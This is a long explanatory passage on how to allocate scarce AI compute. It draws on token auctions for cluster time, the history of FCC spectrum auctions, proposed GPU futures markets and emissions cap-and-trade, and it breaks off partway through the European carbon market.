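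The auction software set a starting price for each resource in each cluster and added up what teams would buy at those prices. It raised the price of any resource for which requests exceeded supply, then recalculated demand, repeating this until no resource was oversubscribed. All buyers paid the same price for the same resource. Because teams bid for whole bundles, none ended up with processors but no memory. Wartime planners had struggled to prevent this kind of mismatch with metals.

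Google tied the starting prices to how full each cluster was. If space in a crowded cluster started at 20 units and space in an emptier one at 8, a team could weigh the 12 units it would save by moving against the work of reconfiguring its software. Teams did shift from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Some teams paid large premiums to stay, which Stokely and colleagues took as a sign of how much engineering time a move would have taken. The results were preliminary and came from the company's own staff. They still show an advantage of prices over a shared job queue, which doesn't show users when another machine would be cheaper for everyone.

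The American ACCESS programme, which allocates time on NSF-funded research computers, has adopted part of this idea. Researchers receive credits that they can exchange for time on different machines without reapplying for each exchange. ACCESS sets its exchange rates from speed benchmarks, though, so faster machines take more credits but a long queue doesn't raise the rate.

### Amazon's hidden price

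In 2009, Amazon began selling spare cloud capacity for real money in what looked like a continuous auction. Customers named the most they would pay for an hour on a "spot" machine. They paid Amazon's changing spot price and lost the machine when that price rose above their bid.

*Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2011) tested whether customers' bids were setting the price. The researchers used Amazon's published price histories to calculate how much of the time each possible bid would have kept a machine running. After they adjusted for each machine's normal price, the results followed the same pattern for different types of machine in different regions, which would be unlikely if these were separate markets, each driven by its own customers. They concluded that about 98% of the time the price came from a hidden minimum, which a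 formula moved at random within a narrow band. Amazon had not disclosed its method, so this is an inference, though a strong one.

A seller can legitimately hide its minimum price, but this misleads anyone who treats the price as a measure of scarcity. A public computer centre that ran an auction would need to publish its minimum prices and the rule for changing them. Otherwise, researchers would reschedule their work in response to price changes that don't reflect scarcity.

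Amazon changed its spot pricing in November 2017. Prices now move gradually with longer-term supply and demand, and customers can still set a maximum price but no longer have to bid. This made planning easier, but a price that moves slowly can't clear a sudden shortage, so Amazon then has to refuse requests or take machines back with two minutes' notice. The monthly point values in wartime food rationing worked in much the same way, except that shortages left shelves empty instead of interrupting computing jobs.

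### Reviewers against bidders

Peer review takes a lot of skilled labour. British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that an allocation review took 60 to 100 person-hours, and DiRAC assesses about 67 applications in a round, judging the science and the computing separately. Letting applicants review one another shifts the work to them but doesn't remove it. If 100 teams each spent three hours on each of five rival proposals, they would use 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. An auction needs software, someone to watch for manipulation, and a little of every user's time in every round. That is far less work than peer review for thousands of small jobs, but the saving would be small for a dozen very large projects a year.

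Auctions are also faster. An auction can reassign a cancelled slot within the hour, while EuroHPC's quickest route takes two working days and AIRR's Gateway route takes about a month. Antypas listed faster and more interactive access among the lessons of NAIRR's first year.

Reviewers are better at judging whether research is worthwhile, but they can only make rough distinctions. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), the average application in the country's 2025 competition scored 3.9 out of 5, and any score above 2.1 was enough for an allotment of ordinary processors, which were plentiful that year. Scores bunched near the top can't reliably rank the proposals on either side of a cut-off. AIRR deals with this openly by using a lottery. Its lottery also sacrifices less value than the cloud company's in the opening example, because everyone in the draw has already passed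 a quality test.

Canada's allocators reduce requests according to their scores and size. Applicants who expect a cut are tempted to ask for too much, as wartime agencies did with steel. If a group needs 60,000 hours and expects to receive 60% of its request, it will ask for 100,000. Bidders gain nothing from inflating their requests, because every extra hour uses up tokens they could spend later.

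Newcomers face obstacles under both methods. NAIRR's reviewers consider a team's experience, and AIRR asked applicants to its open access call for evidence that they had used GPUs before. Zachariadis and colleagues found that early-career researchers without an established supervisor, and people from fields such as biology and the social sciences, had the most trouble with complex applications and unfamiliar software. The quick routes help, as does INCITE's early-career track, which receives 10% of the time and produced 14 awards for 2026. A token system could give a newcomer the same budget as a professor on the first day, but the newcomer would still have to learn how to bid reasonably, and Mirage's experienced users would have had an advantage. The operator can reduce this advantage by publishing past prices and offering software that bids for people who would rather not.

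An award holder who keeps unused hours usually loses nothing until an official takes them back. A token holder who books a machine and leaves it idle gives up the chance to use those tokens elsewhere. People may therefore hoard tokens instead of machine time. The rules at Harvard and Mirage discouraged this without setting an expiry date for tokens.

### Urgency, wealth and merit

Suppose a public cluster auctions one block of 256 GPUs each week for four weeks. Two groups each receive 100 bidding tokens to spend over the four weeks. Group A has little money and a deadline in week two. Group B is rich and wants the block every week. If the auction used cash instead, B could win all four weeks.

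With tokens, A bids 70 for week two and 10 for each of the others, while B bids 25 every week. A gets the week it needs and B gets the other three. B could have won week two by bidding 71, but that would have left it only 29 tokens for the other three weeks. B's wealth doesn't help it in the auction, and A can outbid B by giving up weeks that matter less to A.

Despite this protection, B could rent commercial GPUs for weeks one, three and four, save all its tokens, and bid 100 for week two. A would then lose to a richer group even though neither had spent money in the auction. A ban on selling tokens for cash would not prevent this. The authority could give fewer tokens to groups with large computing budgets elsewhere, but it would have to find out about those budgets and keep checking them.

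A token bid measures how much of its own budget a group would give up, not how important its project is. Two groups with a deadline in week two might both bid 100 tokens, even if one was testing a cancer diagnosis and the other was repeating a published result with a slightly larger model.

Reviewers can notice that someone else has already run the experiment, that the data don't exist, or that the code would run as well on a cheaper machine. They can also take into account benefits to people who aren't bidding, such as researchers elsewhere who would use a published dataset, and risks that the bidder has no reason to consider. AIRR's assessors look at how a team would manage ethical problems, which they couldn't learn from a bid.

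Harvard's arrangement used both kinds of knowledge, and it seems a better model for a public AI computer than either method alone. Reviewers could set each project's token budget once or twice a year, based on its merit and size, and researchers could then bid for particular weeks and machines. If reviewers underrated a good project, it would get less time but would not be shut out. The quick routes could stay as they are, since a 10,000-hour award is too small to justify much bidding.

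Auctions suit the largest training runs less well. One project may need most of the machine for a month, and if several groups want that month, a single auction decides a year's work for all of them. With so few bidders, one group's tactics can determine the result, much as one Mirage user's split bids shut out everyone who needed the whole testbed. A panel that can ask questions and negotiate dates is safer for these runs.

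## Selling by auction: the radio spectrum record

Harvard, Intel and Google auctioned computer time on a small scale and mostly in invented currencies. Radio spectrum is the best-documented case of a government selling scarce rights for real money to a few large, rival companies. A mobile phone company needs frequencies that nobody else nearby is using, and in the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses them. The FCC has chosen licence holders by judging applicants, by lottery and by auction.

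### From hearings to lotteries to auctions

When several firms wanted the same licence, the FCC traditionally held a comparative hearing to decide which would best serve the public interest. In a 1951 article, Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, suggested that the agency lease frequencies to the highest bidder instead. The economist Ronald Coase developed the idea in *The Federal Communications Commission*, published in 1959. He argued that land is scarce too, and nobody expects a commission to decide who gets each plot. If the government clearly defined the rights to a frequency, buyers and sellers could settle who used it. A commissioner asked Coase whether the proposal was "all a big joke" when he presented it to the FCC.

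Hearings were slow, and applicants spent heavily on lawyers. The FCC's 1997 report to Congress on spectrum auctions compared the average time from application to licence under each method. The last column applies those delays to 1,000 idle accelerators that would each rent for $5 an hour.

| Method | Average days to a licence | Value of chip time lost in the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 | $86 million |
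| Lottery | 412 | $49 million |
| Auction | 233 | $28 million |

The methods applied to different services in different years, so the choice of method may not explain the whole difference.

Congress allowed lotteries for spectrum licences in 1981. They attracted almost 400,000 applications for cellular telephone licences, many from people who had no plans to run a telephone company and had bought ready-made applications from specialist firms. In 1989 the winners of the licence for Cape Cod in Massachusetts sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million.

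Coase's reasoning suggests that resale would move the licences to whoever could use them best, as subletting did in the earlier cloud example. Resale did this, but telephone companies spent years buying lottery licences one market at a time before they could offer service across large regions. Unlike a frequency, a chip would be less useful after such a delay.

In August 1993, Congress passed a budget law that allowed the FCC to auction spectrum licences. Congress wanted revenue, but it also told the FCC to avoid excessive concentration of licences and to give small businesses, rural telephone companies, and firms owned by women and minorities a chance to take part. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. Another, which ended in March 1995, sold 99 mobile phone licences for about $7 billion.

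### The simultaneous ascending auction

New Zealand had already shown how an auction could go wrong. In 1990 it sold frequencies by sealed bids, with each winner paying the second-highest bid and no minimum price. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Without a minimum price, a second-price auction raises little money when competition is weak. Bidders also had to guess which of several similar licences to bid for.

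The FCC adopted a different design, based largely on proposals from the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee.

1. Each bidder pays a deposit that determines its eligibility, the largest amount of spectrum it may bid for at once. The FCC measures this in points that reflect a licence's bandwidth and the population it covers.
2. Bidding opens on every licence at the same time and proceeds in rounds.
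3. After each round, the FCC publishes the highest bid on each licence and sets the minimum for the next round, typically 5% to 20% higher.
4. An activity rule makes bidders keep bidding. If the rule requires 80% activity, a firm with 1,000 points must hold the highest bid, or place a new one, on licences worth at least 800 points. If it is active on only 600, its eligibility falls to 600/0.8 = 750. Each firm also has a few waivers for rounds it needs to sit out.
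5. Bidding closes on all the licences together, after a round in which nobody places a new bid or uses a waiver.

Because bidding on all the licences stays open until the end, a firm that is outbid on one can switch to a similar one, and similar licences tend to sell at similar prices. Without the activity rule, firms would wait to see what others bid, and the auction could drag on.

This format works well when licences are substitutes, but it is riskier for a firm that needs several together. Suppose a network company values two licences, North and South, at $100 million together but only $20 million each alone. A northern firm values North at $35 million, and a southern firm values South at $85 million. Bids rise in steps of $10 million.

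| Round | Highest bid for North ($ million) | Highest bid for South ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, network company (after a tie) | 10, network company (after a tie) |
| 2 | 20, northern firm | 20, southern firm |
| 3 | 30, network company | 30, network company |
| 4 | 30, network company | 40, southern firm |
| 5 | 30, network company | 50, network company |
| 6 | 30, network company | 60, southern firm |
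| 7 | 30, network company | 70, network company |
| 8 | 30, network company | 80, southern firm |
| 9 | No new bid | No new bid |

The northern firm drops out in round 4, because its next bid would have to be $40 million. In round 9 the network company would have to bid $90 million for South, which would add only $80 million to the value of what it already has. It stops bidding and is left with North, which is worth $20 million to it without South, at its bid of $30 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. The auction also wastes $15 million of value, because North is worth that much more to the northern firm, which should have won it.

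A cautious network company would refuse to pay more than $20 million for either licence. If the southern firm valued South at only $45 million, the two local firms would then win both licences, which were worth a total of $80 million to them but $100 million to the network company. A laboratory that needs 20,000 linked chips for a training run faces the same choice if a seller offers them in blocks of 1,000.

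### Bidding for packages

Package bidding lets the network company make a single offer for both licences, so that it wins both or neither. In the first case, the local firms can together offer up to $120 million and should outbid the network company. In the second, they can offer at most $80 million, and the network company should win.

The local firms may still fail to coordinate in the first case. Suppose the network company has bid $98 million for the pair, while the northern firm has bid $10 million and the southern firm $50 million. If only one local firm raises its bid, the northern firm would have to go above $48 million, or the southern firm above $88 million, and neither can afford that. Each firm also gains if the other makes most of the increase. If both wait, the network company wins, even though its use is less valuable.

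The number of possible packages also grows quickly. Twenty different lots can form more than a million combinations, so bidders have to choose a few to bid on and the auctioneer needs software to find the best set of compatible bids. The FCC allowed package bids for only one block of licences when it sold frequencies around 700 MHz in 2008. Several European countries have used more complex package auctions, in which a winner's price depends on the bids it displaces. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Orange and Sunrise each won 160 MHz, but Orange paid about 155 million Swiss francs and Sunrise about 482 million. Such a difference is hard to explain to shareholders of the company that paid more, even when the auctioneer has followed the rules.

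Package bids for compute seem worth the trouble when a job needs many linked chips for an unbroken period. Someone renting eight accelerators for a week can use an ordinary price list.

### Signals in the last three digits

Open bidding also lets rivals communicate. In an FCC sale that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa where McLeod had been the leading bidder and US West had shown no previous interest. McLeod could read the last three digits as a threat to keep raising its costs in Iowa unless it gave up the Rochester licence. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

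The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz examined the whole sale in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002). Only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. Other differences between them and the remaining bidders could explain part of that discount. Three firms settled antitrust cases over the sale with the Justice Department.

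The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a short list of amounts, so they could no longer use the digits of a bid to send messages. It later hid bidders' identities until the auction had ended. This makes it harder to punish a rival, but bidders can still do so if they recognise the rival by the regions it wants. If only five or six laboratories took part in a compute auction, a bid for 50,000 linked chips might identify the bidder almost as well as a name would.

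### Germany's two-round auction

In October 1999 Germany auctioned ten similar blocks of mobile spectrum, and only two large firms had a realistic chance. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five of the blocks and 20 million for the other five. The minimum increase was 10%, which would raise the lower bid to almost exactly 20 million. Its rival, T-Mobil, read the first bid as "a clear offer" to take five blocks each at 20 million. T-Mobil bid 20 million for the cheaper five, Mannesmann did not bid again, and the auction ended after two rounds.

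Neither firm needed a secret agreement. Suppose two firms each value all ten blocks at 30 million per block. If both keep bidding for all ten, the price rises to 30 million and neither makes a profit. If they stop at 20 million with five blocks each, each makes a profit of 50 million. Economists call this demand reduction, and it can occur whenever bidding for a few more units raises the price a buyer pays for all its other units.

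A high minimum price limits what bidders can gain this way. The economist Paul Klemperer recommended a sealed final round, which makes it harder for bidders to settle on a split of the licences and gives weaker firms a chance. Germany's next sale, for third-generation (3G) licences in 2000, used a new structure in which four, five or six firms could win. It attracted seven bidders and raised 98.8 billion marks, about €51 billion. The sale took place during a stock market boom and offered a different product, so the new structure explains only part of the result. Germany also kept open bidding, so the new structure addressed weak competition more than demand reduction.

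### NextWave and bids on credit

The FCC reserved its C block of mobile licences for small companies and let them pay over ten years. They received a 25% discount, paid 10% down, and owed only interest for the first six years. Winning bids totalled about $10.2 billion when the auction ended in May 1996, or roughly $40 per resident covered. Large firms had paid cash in the 1995 sale, at about $15 per resident for the same amount of spectrum.

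Cheap credit let bidders gamble. Consider a licence that will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal odds. A firm paying cash should bid no more than $100 million. A firm that pays 10% down and can abandon the licence loses only its deposit if the value falls. It breaks even at a bid *b* where

½(150 − *b*) = ½(0.1*b*),

which gives *b* ≈ $136 million. The careful firm loses to the one that intends to default if things go badly.

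NextWave won 63 C-block licences for about $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and sold the spectrum again in January 2001 for almost $16 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation. NextWave therefore kept licences it had barely used and later sold many of them to larger operators, by which time customers had waited most of a decade for the spectrum.

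The FCC stopped offering instalment plans and now requires full payment soon after an auction. A compute seller should be even stricter, since chips frozen in a bankruptcy lose value throughout the case. It could take payment a month in advance and keep the right to reassign the hours immediately if a payment fails. This would protect the seller without making a start-up pay three years' rent on the first day.

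### DISH and the small-business discount

The FCC still gave discounts to small bidders after it ended instalment plans. In an auction of AWS-3 mobile licences that ended in January 2015, two young companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, bid about $13.3 billion for the licences they won and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business credits. The satellite television company DISH owned 85% of each. DISH and the two companies had also bid on many of the same licences, so rivals may have mistaken a single competitor for three.

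The FCC concluded that DISH effectively controlled both companies and denied the credits in August 2015. The companies then kept the licences they could pay for and gave up 197 others, for which they had bid about $3.4 billion. In July 2015, the FCC had capped the total credit one bidder could claim, setting the limit at $150 million for its next big sale, and banned most joint bidding agreements between separate applicants. A credit cap works better than closer ownership checks alone because it limits the loss when a disguised bidder passes those checks.

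A discount for AI start-ups would attract the same kind of arrangement. Laboratories and chip companies already invest in smaller firms, and a laboratory could fund a start-up to buy discounted compute and use it on the laboratory's behalf. The authority would need to examine who owns the start-up's shares, who pays for the compute, who can direct the work and who gets the results.

### The 2026 sale

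The FCC's general power to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023, for the first time since 1993. Congress restored it in July 2025, until September 2034. Under a narrower law passed in December 2024, the FCC had already begun preparing to sell unused AWS-3 licences, most of which Northstar and SNR had given up.

Bidding opened on 2 June 2026 for 200 licences that had been inactive for more than ten years, according to Telecompaper's *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences*. They covered more than 100 million people in places including Chicago, New York and Boston. Seventeen companies qualified, and the sale ended after 22 rounds (Telecompaper, *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*). It raised $3.57 billion (SatNews, *$3.57 Billion Milestone*, 2026), which is close to what Northstar and SNR had offered for their 197 licences eleven years earlier. Most of the money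 will help telephone companies replace equipment from suppliers that the government considers a security risk.

The FCC recovered its revenue, at least before inflation, but not the years of lost service. In November 2026 it was preparing a larger sale of upper C-band frequencies. Law360's *FCC To Kick Off Upper C-Band Auction In Wireless Biz Boost* describes the sale as long awaited by the industry.

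### Paying to keep a rival out

The highest bidder may not have the best use for a resource, because a bid can also reflect foreclosure value, which is what a buyer gains by keeping the resource from its rivals. In a 2013 filing to the FCC, the US Justice Department argued that a large mobile company might pay for spectrum partly to stop competitors from improving their service.

Suppose a month on a large cluster would earn laboratory A $3 million from its own work. It would earn laboratory B $8 million, including $6 million from customers who leave A. B will pay up to $8 million. A will pay up to $9 million and so outbid B, because it gains $3 million from using the cluster and avoids losing $6 million.

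If B had won, the two laboratories' combined profit would have risen by $2 million, compared with $3 million when A wins. But customers would also have gained from a better or cheaper product. If that gain is worth $4 million, B's use is worth $6 million to society, twice as much as A's. If it is worth less than $1 million, A should win. An authority can't tell from the bids which case it faces, so it would have to study competition between the laboratories.

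Regulators use two main limits to prevent foreclosure. An ownership cap restricts how much one firm may hold. The FCC applied a general cap to mobile spectrum from 1994 until the start of 2003. A set-aside reserves a share of the total for a class of users, such as new entrants.

Either limit can bring in more bidders. Britain had four mobile operators in 2000 when it offered five 3G licences and reserved the largest for a newcomer. Thirteen firms bid, and the sale raised £22.5 billion. The Netherlands had five operators and offered five licences without reserving any, so few newcomers saw any point in competing. Klemperer, who helped to design the British sale, calculated that Britain raised about €650 per resident and the Netherlands €170. The Dutch sale also came a few months later, when investors were less enthusiastic.

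Discounts can have a similar effect. In *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton estimated that preferences for firms owned by women and minorities raised revenue from a 1994 auction of paging licences by $45 million, or 12%. Competition from the favoured firms made large companies pay more for the other licences. The estimate depends on what the large companies would have paid without that competition, which nobody can observe.

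Evidence on competition after the auction is more mixed.

- **Canada, 2008.** The government set aside spectrum for new entrants. Larger companies had bought the three main start-ups, Wind, Mobilicity and Public Mobile, by 2016. But Vidéotron, a cable company in Quebec, built a lasting mobile business with its licences and took over Wind's successor in 2023.
- **Germany, 2000.** Two of the six winners of 3G licences never built lasting networks, although each had paid about €8 billion. Extra winners did not produce extra competitors.
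- **United States, 2017.** The FCC reserved some low-frequency spectrum for companies that held little of it. T-Mobile spent about $8 billion in the sale and used the frequencies to extend its coverage quickly. Verizon won nothing and AT&T bought little, so T-Mobile might have done well without the reservation.

Thomas Hazlett and Roberto Muñoz found in a 2009 study of mobile markets that customers gain far more from plentiful spectrum and strong competition than governments gain from high auction prices. This finding supports limits that produce real competitors and counts against those that leave spectrum idle, as the C-block set-aside did. The record suggests that a set-aside helps when the entrant already has a related business and enough money to survive, but is a poor way to create a company from nothing.

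An ownership cap on compute would also slow large training runs. The run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example takes 62.5 million H100-hours. In an auction of 50,000 H100s, a laboratory that won them all could finish in 52 days. With a 20% cap, it could win only 10,000 and would need 260 days. The cap would have to include chips that each bidder rents elsewhere. Otherwise, a laboratory could stay under the cap in the auction while taking long leases on all the private capacity its rivals could use.

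### From frequencies to chip-hours

A spectrum licence typically lasts ten to fifteen years, and its holder can usually expect to renew it. Unused chip-hours can't be stored, and each chip gradually wears out and faces competition from newer ones. H100 rents rose in early 2026, so ageing chips don't always become cheaper, but a seller can't count on such an increase.

The FCC can spend months on one sale because the result will stand for a decade. Chip time is short-lived, so a compute auction would have to be fast and frequent, with leases of perhaps one to six months. A firm that lost could try again soon, so mistakes would do less harm and firms would be less likely to get stuck with half a bundle. But bidders who meet every month can learn to take turns winning and punish anyone who breaks the pattern. Cramton and Schwartz found retaliation within a single auction, and a monthly series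 would offer many more opportunities for it.

Governments can free up spectrum by moving its current users, but they cannot create more. New chips arrive every quarter, so a laboratory that wanted to keep compute from a rival for several years would have to keep buying the new supply, which would be expensive. In a race where a few months' lead is valuable, though, buying up one quarter's capacity might be enough.

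Compute is harder for a government to auction than spectrum, mainly because the government controls the right to transmit but does not own most chips. It can auction time on public computers, or it can cap total compute use and auction permits, as some governments do for emissions. To auction privately owned compute, the government would first have to buy it, seize it or order its owners to take part. Cloud companies could hold auctions voluntarily, but Nvidia says it does not sell to the highest bidder, and private sellers may prefer long-term customers.

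### The OneChronos auction plan

In July 2025 the exchange operator OneChronos and Auctionomics, which Milgrom co-founded, announced plans for a package auction of GPU time. The auction would let buyers express preferences that a price list can't handle. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon 2025) gives the example of a customer who prefers B200s but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. Another customer might let someone with an urgent job interrupt its work in exchange for a lower price. The auction software would consider all the buyers and sellers together and look for the most valuable combination.

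The designers first had to decide what to sell, because customers think in tokens while data centres offer clusters for certain periods. According to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, Milgrom said they had found a standard building block but would not describe it. OneChronos named no participants. A competitor, Compute Exchange, said it had held a GPU auction earlier that year.

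In September 2025 the partners hinted that the launch was imminent. There appears to be no public report of a completed sale since, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the design works for chips. The shortage may have hurt the exchange's chances, because package auctions need sellers with capacity to offer. A cloud company that can fill its data centre with one long contract has little reason to reveal its prices on an exchange.

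### Futures on GPU rents

Other companies want to trade contracts on the price of compute rather than the chips themselves. In May 2026 CME Group, an American futures exchange, announced plans for contracts based on Silicon Data's daily benchmarks for on-demand GPU rental prices. In August CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October for H100 and B200 contracts, subject to regulatory review. Each would cover 730 GPU-hours, about one chip for a month, with expiry dates up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. The exchange would settle them in cash.

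Suppose a start-up will need 100 H100s for a month next summer. That is 73,000 GPU-hours, so it buys 100 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index has risen to $3.50 by then, the contracts pay $73,000. The start-up rents its chips for $255,500, so its net cost is $182,500, which is the $2.50 an hour it planned for. If its cloud company charges $4 because the start-up needs fast networking, its net cost rises to $3 an hour. If every cloud company is full, the start-up has $73,000 but no chips, because futures spread the risk of price changes and don't allocate the hardware.

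They could affect allocation indirectly. A cloud company that can lock in future rents may find it easier to borrow for new data centres, and a small laboratory can plan a larger project if its costs are predictable. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended better financial markets for compute to help start-ups and academics get access.

Exchanges need a reliable price before any of this can work. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The CFTC notes that companies set most prices in private deals, that rents vary widely by provider, region and contract, and that a few dominant suppliers may have considerable power over prices. Some indices use list prices that the suppliers choose. The CFTC asked how an exchange could stop a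 supplier from moving an index by changing its list price or by steering its chips to or away from a particular platform.

A trader with 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 from a rise of ten cents an hour in the index. If only a few thousand GPU-hours determine the index on a given day, the trader could overpay by several dollars for each one and still make a large profit. Andrawes Bahou, the head of the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indices based on short-term rentals would probably be manipulated this way. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, sees a practical use for the futures but worries that related companies could trade with each other to create an appearance of demand. Both views appear in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times* and The Information.

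Even if nobody manipulates it, an index of on-demand rents responds slowly to a shortage, so a start-up with futures might receive no compensation just when it couldn't find a chip. An index based on new contracts of one to three months would follow scarcity better, though there are fewer such deals and most are private.

Traders also can't store chip-hours to sell later. An oil trader who expects a shortage can fill a tank now, which raises today's price and lowers the later one. Without that option, compute rents may jump more sharply. The CFTC points to electricity as an earlier case of a product that users must consume as it arrives. Electricity has futures markets, so a futures market doesn't require a product that can be stored.

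In September the regulator extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because of what it called novel or complex issues, according to the Korean report *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래* (아이뉴스24, 2026). More than 100 responses had arrived by the end of October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, provided that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime, so trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027.

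Intercontinental Exchange and Architect are developing contracts to rival CME's, each based on a different benchmark, according to Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product. If the exchanges split trading among several thin indices, each will be easier to manipulate. An authority planning a compute auction could help by publishing its winning prices, with the chip type, networking and length of each lease, since few other sellers do.

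## Issuing tradable permits: the emissions record

A government that owns few chips has little compute to auction, but it can cap total use and issue permits for that amount. Governments have done this with air pollution on a large scale since 1995. The United States did it for sulphur dioxide and the European Union for carbon dioxide. China built a carbon market without a fixed cap, and one recent proposal for AI has much the same design.

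### How cap-and-trade works

1. The authority sets a cap, such as 120 tonnes of pollution a year.
2. It issues one permit for each tonne, free of charge or by auction.
3. Firms measure their emissions with methods that the authority can check.
4. Firms buy and sell permits.
5. After the year ends, each firm surrenders a permit for every tonne it emitted and pays a penalty for any shortfall.
6. If the rules allow banking, a firm can keep leftover permits for later years.

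Suppose two power plants, one new and one old, each emit 100 tonnes, and the authority gives each 60 permits. Each tonne cut costs $1 more than the last at the new plant and $3 more at the old one.

| | Cut without trade | Cost | Cut with trade | Cost of the cut | Permit sales or purchases | Net cost with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plant | 40 tonnes | $800 | 60 tonnes | $1,800 | Sells 20 for $1,200 | $600 |
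| Old plant | 40 tonnes | $2,400 | 20 tonnes | $600 | Buys 20 for $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Both | 80 tonnes | $3,200 | 80 tonnes | $2,400 | | $2,400 |

Permits trade at $60 because, at that price, cutting one more tonne would cost each plant $60, so neither gains from further trade. Pollution falls by as much as it would without trade, at three-quarters of the cost. The authority does not need to know which plant can cut more cheaply.

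### Who receives the permits

David Montgomery showed in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972) that the final use of permits need not depend on who receives them first. If the old plant had received all 120 permits, it would have sold 40 to the new plant for $2,400. The old plant would still have emitted 80 tonnes and the new one 40, but the new plant would have been much poorer. A firm that uses a free permit gives up the $60 it could have earned by selling it, so it has the same reason to cut pollution as a firm that has to buy one.

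In theory, the initial allocation of permits doesn't affect how much each firm pollutes, provided that trading is cheap, no firm can move the price, and firms can't earn more free permits by changing their behaviour. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff tested this in a 2013 study of a Los Angeles smog market, where chance had partly determined how many permits a plant received. They found no clear sign that plants with more free permits polluted more.

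Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) works out what a dominant firm would do. Suppose that, in the example, one large company owns the old plant, and many small plants that accept the market price replace the new one.

| Large company's free permits | Large company's emissions | Permit price | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 88 tonnes | $68 | $2,528 |
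| 80 | 80 tonnes | $60 | $2,400 |
| 0 | 64 tonnes | $44 | $2,912 |

A company large enough to influence the permit price has no reason to do so only if it starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. If it has more, it holds some back to raise the price, and if it has fewer, it buys less than it should to keep the price down. An authority can't easily work out the right number for each company. This matters for compute permits because a handful of laboratories would dominate the market.

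The company in Hahn's model only wants to spend less on permits or earn more from them. Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder pointed out in 1989 that a firm may also buy permits to raise its competitors' costs. This is the same foreclosure problem that arises in spectrum auctions, and free permits make it worse by giving the largest incumbent a stock to withhold. Limiting how many permits one laboratory may hold would help, as would making permits expire quickly.

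### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Congress created the sulphur dioxide market in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Trading covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and nearly all large fossil-fuel power plants from 2000. Plants received most of their permits free, based mainly on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87. Those years were over before the law was enacted, so nobody could burn more coal to claim more permits. Instruments in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, and a plant that emitted more than its permits allowed owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation.

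Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the programme in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Power plants' emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. The cap caused much of the fall in emissions, though railway deregulation also contributed by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to ship east.

Trading itself saved less than many people expected. In 2000, Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues estimated that it could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a rule that set the same emission rate for every plant. They also estimated that plants missed most of the possible savings in the first two years. In 2018, Ron Chan, Maureen Cropper and colleagues put the actual saving in 2002 at about $200 million.

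The later study also found that trading made the health effects worse. A permit covered a ton of sulphur dioxide anywhere in the country, however many people lived downwind, and plants west of the Mississippi had sold permits to plants in the more crowded East. Trading added about $2.4 billion of health damage in 2002, compared with a case in which plants emitted only what their own permits allowed. That was roughly twelve times the money trading saved, though the cap still did far more good than harm.

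The government's attempt to fix this destroyed the market. A 2005 rule would have made eastern plants surrender two permits per ton from 2010, and the price rose above $1,200. A court rejected the rule in 2008. Its replacement, announced in 2011, gave each state its own limit and did not accept the old permits. At the 2012 auction, permits sold for less than a dollar. The old cap of 8.95 million tons was still in place, but other rules had cut plants' emissions far below it.

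Firms that had cut emissions early and banked their permits saw the permits lose nearly all their value. They had no claim to compensation, because a permit was not a property right under the 1990 law. A compute authority would need the same freedom to change its rules, since algorithmic progress lets developers do more under any fixed limit. It could reduce permit holders' losses by issuing permits that last only a few months and by publishing in advance what would make it lower the cap.

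### The European carbon market

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 and covered more than 10,000 power stations and factories. National governments set the first limits, using poor data and listening to companies that wanted generous ones. They had to give away at least 95% of the permits. Verified figures published in spring 2006 showed that emissions for 2005 were about 4% below the number of permits. The price fell from about €30 a tonne to less than half that within weeks. Firms could not carry these permits over into 2008, so by the end of 2007 a permit cost only a few cents.

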